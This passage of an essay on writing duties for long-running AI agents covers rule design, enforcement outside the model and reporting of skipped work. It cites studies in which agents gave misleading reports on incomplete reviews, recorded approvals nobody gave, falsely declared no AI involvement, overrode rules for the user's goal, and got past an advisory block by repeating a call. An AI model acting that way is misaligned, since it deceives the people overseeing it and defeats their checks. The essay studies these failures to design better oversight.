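2. Give each one the authority of its source. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline.
3. Discard any instruction that conflicts with a higher one, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake.
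4. Follow the rest.

Text from tools has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. The same goes for the assistant's own earlier messages.

Anthropic relies more on explanation. It wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude to read, using human terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Its previous constitution was a list of separate principles, but Anthropic now argues that a model can apply broad principles in new situations only if it understands why its developer wants a behaviour. The company also accepts that specific rules have advantages, such as making a model's actions more predictable.

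### Rules and reasons under load

An explicit rule suits a long task because it leaves the agent little to work out when the time comes to apply it. Even after four hundred tool calls, following "Name every unread file in the report" requires no weighing of interests. Software can also pin such a rule so that it survives compaction, and can often check whether the agent followed it. A duty like "care about the reader's understanding" is much harder to pin or check.

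Rules fail in cases their author did not foresee. If the accountant's folder contained a database and the agent skipped half of its tables, a rule about unread files would not strictly apply. An agent that knew the rule was meant to show the accountant what still needs checking could work out that it should list the skipped tables too. The reason may also survive after the rule's text is gone. The best evidence for including reasons comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that adding them to example transcripts helped, though they did not test reports at the end of long jobs.

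Giving an agent the reasons for a duty has a drawback, because the agent also has reasons to finish the task. When the agents that Lee and colleagues tested broke a rule, they usually cited the user's goal. An agent that is allowed to weigh a duty against its purpose can conclude that the purpose permits an exception. OpenAI tried to prevent this in 2025 by stating that the assistant must keep to the agreed scope even when leaving it seems to be in the user's best interest.

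A rule can therefore specify when a duty applies and what the agent must produce, while a short reason helps the agent apply the duty to cases the rule missed. This division is an inference from separate results. A direct test would train or prompt the same model with the rule alone, the reason alone, and both, then compare compliance on short and long tasks.

### Drafting choices and the evidence for them

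Six choices follow from the experiments, but the support for them is uneven:

| Drafting choice | Closest evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Name the moment when the duty applies | Diep: "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" worked far better than a general call for honesty | Moderate, from short conversations |
| Ask for a trace that a log can check | Shin: a program reading logs was far more accurate than judges reading text | Strong for detecting violations; no direct evidence that it prevents them |
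| Keep few rules in force at once | Vasileva: models followed a smaller share of rules as rules were added | Strong for rules about short texts, mixed for coding agents |
| Say whether "finish the task" yields to the duty | McCauley and colleagues: compliance rose when the rule told the model to ignore attempts to override it | Moderate; the pressure came from a user's request, not from a long task |
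| Count the report as part of the task | Smyth and colleagues: most reports on incomplete reviews misled, although the prompt asked for the scope | Weak; shows the problem but doesn't test the remedy |
| Restate the rule at the point of action | Kariyappa and Suh: a reminder after the conflicting message sharply reduced violations of format rules | Moderate, mostly from format rules |

A good trigger for a duty is an event in the agent's own work, such as calling the delete tool or starting the final report. A phrase such as "where appropriate" leaves the agent to notice without a cue that the duty is due, which models did less reliably in the long conversations that Zhang and colleagues tested. "Before calling the delete tool, show the user the list of files" gives the agent a cue at the right time, and software can detect the same event.

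OpenAI's 2025 text offers a good model by calling for a structured record of the agreed scope. The suggested fields include the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. The platform can compare each tool call with this record without interpreting the agent's prose. An agent's statement that it stayed within the budget would be much weaker evidence, since agents in Lee's experiments recorded approvals that nobody had given.

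Compliance probably depends on how many rules apply to the same piece of work, not on how long the document is. McMillan detected no harm from longer instruction files, and rules for other sections of a document barely affected the strongest models that Goldstein and colleagues tested. A writer can therefore include a rule about deletions and a rule about reports without the two interfering much, as long as the writer specifies when each applies.

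A trained specification is limited by the number of duties the developer can demonstrate. If a developer has the resources to demonstrate only fifty properly, adding two hundred more may produce a document that the model can recite but often doesn't follow.

Most long-task prompts tell the agent to finish, but few explain what to do if finishing would break another instruction. The writer should put the answer in the duty itself: "If you cannot finish without breaking this rule, stop and report what remains." Any exception for emergencies should name the emergency and the person who can authorise the exception.

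Examples of a duty should include the conflicts an agent will face when carrying it out. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 Model Spec is that many of its added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The trading experiment by Baines and colleagues makes this objection more important, because a few conflicting examples determined which motive prevailed. An example in which an agent has no reason to hide a gap teaches little about reporting one that makes the whole job look unfinished. A more useful example would show an agent that has almost finished a review, faces a deadline and an impatient user, and still lists the twelve files it didn't open.

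The duty to report gaps can be written into the task itself. If the request is "review the folder" and a separate instruction says to list gaps, an agent can treat the work as done once it has a result. Writing "the task is complete when the report lists the files you did not read" means an agent that omits the list has not completed the task. This wording also gives a grader something to score, which may be the larger benefit, though the effect on released models is a guess.

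A reminder of a duty should come when the agent can still act on it. A single message naming the broken disclosure rule sharply raised compliance in all four agents that Yang, He and Zhou tested. If a duty is due at the end of the task, software could send such a message when the agent submits a draft, before anyone receives it. A reminder at the end of the original prompt is less promising because Mittal found that it produced only small average gains. Reminders did little to improve compliance with bans that required the agent to abandon its work.

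### When a required trace becomes a ritual

Each of these choices has a drawback. OpenAI warns in the 2025 Model Spec that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve every request automatically. They may then approve a dangerous action without reading the request.

Agents can also produce empty traces. Some of the coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested ticked a box stating that no AI had taken part. The models in Shin's study almost always recorded a reason for each decision, but the recorded reason may not have affected the decision. A trace is worth requiring if other evidence could show that it is false. "List the files you opened" meets this standard because someone can check the list against the log, but "Confirm that you reviewed everything carefully" does not.

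Reminders also add to the load. Suppose a reminder takes 60 tokens and an agent makes 500 tool calls, three of them irreversible. Repeating the reminder before every call adds 30,000 tokens, while repeating it before only the irreversible ones adds 180. Frequent reminders can also prompt actions that aren't due. In the simulated week of errands, forced half-hourly checks nearly tripled the false alarms. Pauses and reminders should therefore depend on what the agent is about to do, not on how much time has passed.

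### Enforcing duties outside the model

A rival view is that nobody should rely on wording to enforce an important duty. If an agent must never pay an invoice without two signatures, the payment software can reject invoices that lack them. This check doesn't depend on what the agent remembers, how it interprets the user's goal or how many rules are in its prompt.

This works best for single forbidden actions. Procedures are harder to enforce, because the agent can go wrong before it attempts anything that software would block. A check that runs only when the accountant's agent submits its report can find unread files and send the agent back to them. But it can't undo a batched call that broke the instruction to open the files one at a time.

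Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, state the condition in general form. An ideal check whose decisions bind the agent preserves a procedure exactly when it runs at every point where the agent could first depart from it. Their system comes closer to this than a check on final actions does. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a language model turns the written policy into a graph. Each node is a step, such as identifying the customer, with a condition that shows when it is done.
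2. Software stores the agent's position in the graph for every open request, so the position does not depend on the conversation history.
3. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model, the verifier, moves through the graph until it reaches a step that the agent hasn't completed. Facts about eligibility count only if a tool result confirms them.
4. The software gives the agent an instruction for that step.
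5. If the agent tries to change an account before the graph allows it, the software removes the call and runs the verifier again.

They tested it on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of tau²-bench, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. Their main measure, the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded, rose from 42% to 62% on average across the three domains. Retail barely changed (60% to 61%), while telecom rose from 19% to 61%. The telecom policy has far more requirements about the order of steps, and much of its troubleshooting consists of advice to the customer, which involves no account change that an ordinary guard could intercept. A guard that checked only proposed changes left telecom at 20%.

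In a separate audit of telecom runs, 56.2% of runs with PolicyGuide were both correct and procedurally valid, compared with 17.5% of baseline runs. The other 43.8% of PolicyGuide runs were incorrect, procedurally invalid, or both.

The most useful result for writers comes from taking the system apart. Each figure is again the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded:

| Setup | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (40 tasks) | Telecom (40 tasks) |
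|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46% | 58% | 25% |
| Graph placed in the agent's system prompt | 48% | 35% | 33% |
| Verifier with the policy text but no graph | 52% | 58% | 35% |
| Verifier with the graph | 62% | 73% | 68% |

Giving the agent the whole procedure graph to follow by itself barely helped in two domains, and in retail the agent completed nine fewer tasks out of 40. The same graph helped in all three domains when another process tracked the agent's place in it and supplied one step at a time. This supports restating a rule when the agent needs to act on it over writing a more thorough prompt. The samples are small, and none of the conditions varied task length, so the table shows that tracking raises success but not that it slows the decline as tasks get longer.

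PolicyGuide also still depends on language models. The verifier reads the conversation and can misjudge whether a step is done. In the version Kang and colleagues tested, the block is advisory. It stops only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent can get through by immediately repeating the call. A company that needs certainty would have to keep the block active, which could leave an agent stuck when the verifier is wrong.

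Some checks can work without relying on the conversation. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had a language model control a simulated robot arm by writing code. The prompt forbade touching an obstacle. The agent identified the obstacle, restated the ban, and then usually hit the obstacle anyway. Xu and colleagues added tools that made the agent draw a route and rejected any route that crossed a box around the obstacle. The tools stored the box outside the agent's context, so it couldn't get lost among hundreds of steps of conversation. Other tools chose a safe angle for gripping an object beside the obstacle.

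With GPT-6 Astra, the share of runs that left the obstacle in place rose by 57.5 points to 91.9%, and task success rose from 50.0% to 81.2%. Only part of the gain came from better protection of the rule, because Xu says the agent had been poor at finding a route around things and the new tools helped it plan one. A firm check can therefore raise compliance without lowering task success when it comes with a workable alternative. Lee's scenarios had no such alternative, and a block would have left the agent with unfinished work to report.

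Outside enforcement also needs a condition that software can evaluate. A program can test whether a route enters a box or a payment exceeds a limit, and it can list the files an agent never opened. It usually can't decide whether a summary overstates how certain its findings are, or whether a maintainer would want to know about an awkward workaround. Duties that require such judgments still depend on the model, perhaps with another model to check it.

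### Instructions fetched when needed

A middle course is to keep most rules out of the context until they are needed. Coding agents already do this with skills, which are folders of written instructions for a kind of job, such as deploying a service. *@SKILLS* (Yin, Li and colleagues, July 2026) counted 56,804 public skills. Installing a skill normally adds a short description of it to the system prompt of every session, and the agent loads the rest if it matches the description to a request. If the agent misses a relevant skill, the user isn't notified.

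Yin and colleagues propose that the user or agent should refer to a skill by its path and read it at the point of use. Only a skill that must start without being asked would keep a one-line description in the prompt, which takes about 50 to 100 tokens. They estimate that an agent can reliably match fewer than a hundred such descriptions, but they infer this from other research on long prompts. SylphAI, the lead company behind the proposal, also makes a product that uses it.

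Fetching instructions when they are needed puts them next to the work, where they should be easier to follow, and gives the agent fewer to attend to at the start. But the agent may not fetch them. When Dang and colleagues gave agents only a link to a project's guidelines, most never read them. Fetching is especially unsuitable for a duty to disclose skipped work, because an agent that hasn't noticed the gap has no reason to look up the duty. Even if the details are in a file, the trigger for reading them should stay in the prompt or in software. For example, the prompt could include "Before deleting anything, read deletion-rules.md and follow it."

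The last three words of that instruction matter because, under the 2025 Model Spec, text that arrives through a tool has no authority by default, so an agent could correctly treat a fetched rule as only information. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI relaxed this slightly that October, so that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implied authority if this fits the user's intent. An explicit grant of authority is safer, but it still won't stop every agent from overruling the fetched rule, since Lee's agents had nearly always seen the document rules they broke.

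### A weak clause rewritten

"Be transparent about limitations" is a typical disclosure duty. OpenAI added a section with a similar heading, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", in August 2026. Such a phrase is fine as a heading, but as the whole instruction it leaves out which limitations count, when the accountant's agent should mention them, and what the agent should do if mentioning them makes the job look unfinished. The agent could arguably satisfy it with a general remark that AI can make mistakes.

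A version for agents that review sets of files could read:

> Just before you send the final report, compare the list of assigned files with the tool log. Under the heading "Not reviewed", name every file that you did not open in full. If there are none, write "None". The reader will use this section to decide what to check again. If you run out of time, or someone tells you to finish, send the report with the gaps listed. The review is complete only when the report contains this section.

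The phrase "just before you send the final report" ties the duty to an event, so the agent doesn't have to notice during the review when a limitation becomes worth mentioning. Software can also repeat the instruction when the agent starts to send the report.

The clause requires a comparison with the log because the agent's context may not show every file that was opened. Compaction can remove earlier tool calls, and subagents may have read some of the files. The software therefore has to keep the full log, including the subagents' calls, and make it available to the agent. Otherwise the agent would have to reconstruct hundreds of steps from memory.

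"Every file that you did not open in full" replaces "limitations", which could mean almost anything. "In full" is necessary because many of Smyth's agents had accessed every file but read less than half of the lines. A program can use the lines the tools returned to find which assigned files the agent didn't fully open, then compare them with the files named in the report. It can't check whether the agent used what it opened, so the section doesn't cover how carefully the agent reviewed each file.

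Requiring an agent to write "None" when it has no unread files makes it state whether it read everything. Many reports in OverclaimBench didn't mention their unread files, which gives a reader nothing definite to challenge. Under the new clause, an agent with unread files must name them, write something false or visibly omit the section. This might not make agents more honest, but it would make the dishonest reports easy to find. Agents could also start writing "None" out of habit, so the deployer should occasionally include a file that the agent can't open and check that the report names it.

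The sentence about the reader gives a reason, which may help the agent when the folder contains something other than files, such as the half-read database. The sentence is short because the rest of the clause doesn't depend on the agent finding the reason persuasive.

The next sentence gives the agent a permitted way to stop, so at a deadline it no longer has to choose between disobeying the user and claiming work it hasn't done. The last sentence makes the section part of the deliverable and lets the software reject a report that omits it.

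Unlike the original, the rewritten duty doesn't cover weak assumptions or uncertain currency conversions. A deployer who needs those disclosed should write a separate duty for each and specify when in the task it applies. The rewrite also leaves the agent with less to do, because software that can compute the list of unopened files can also insert it into the report. The agent then only has to explain why it didn't open those files.
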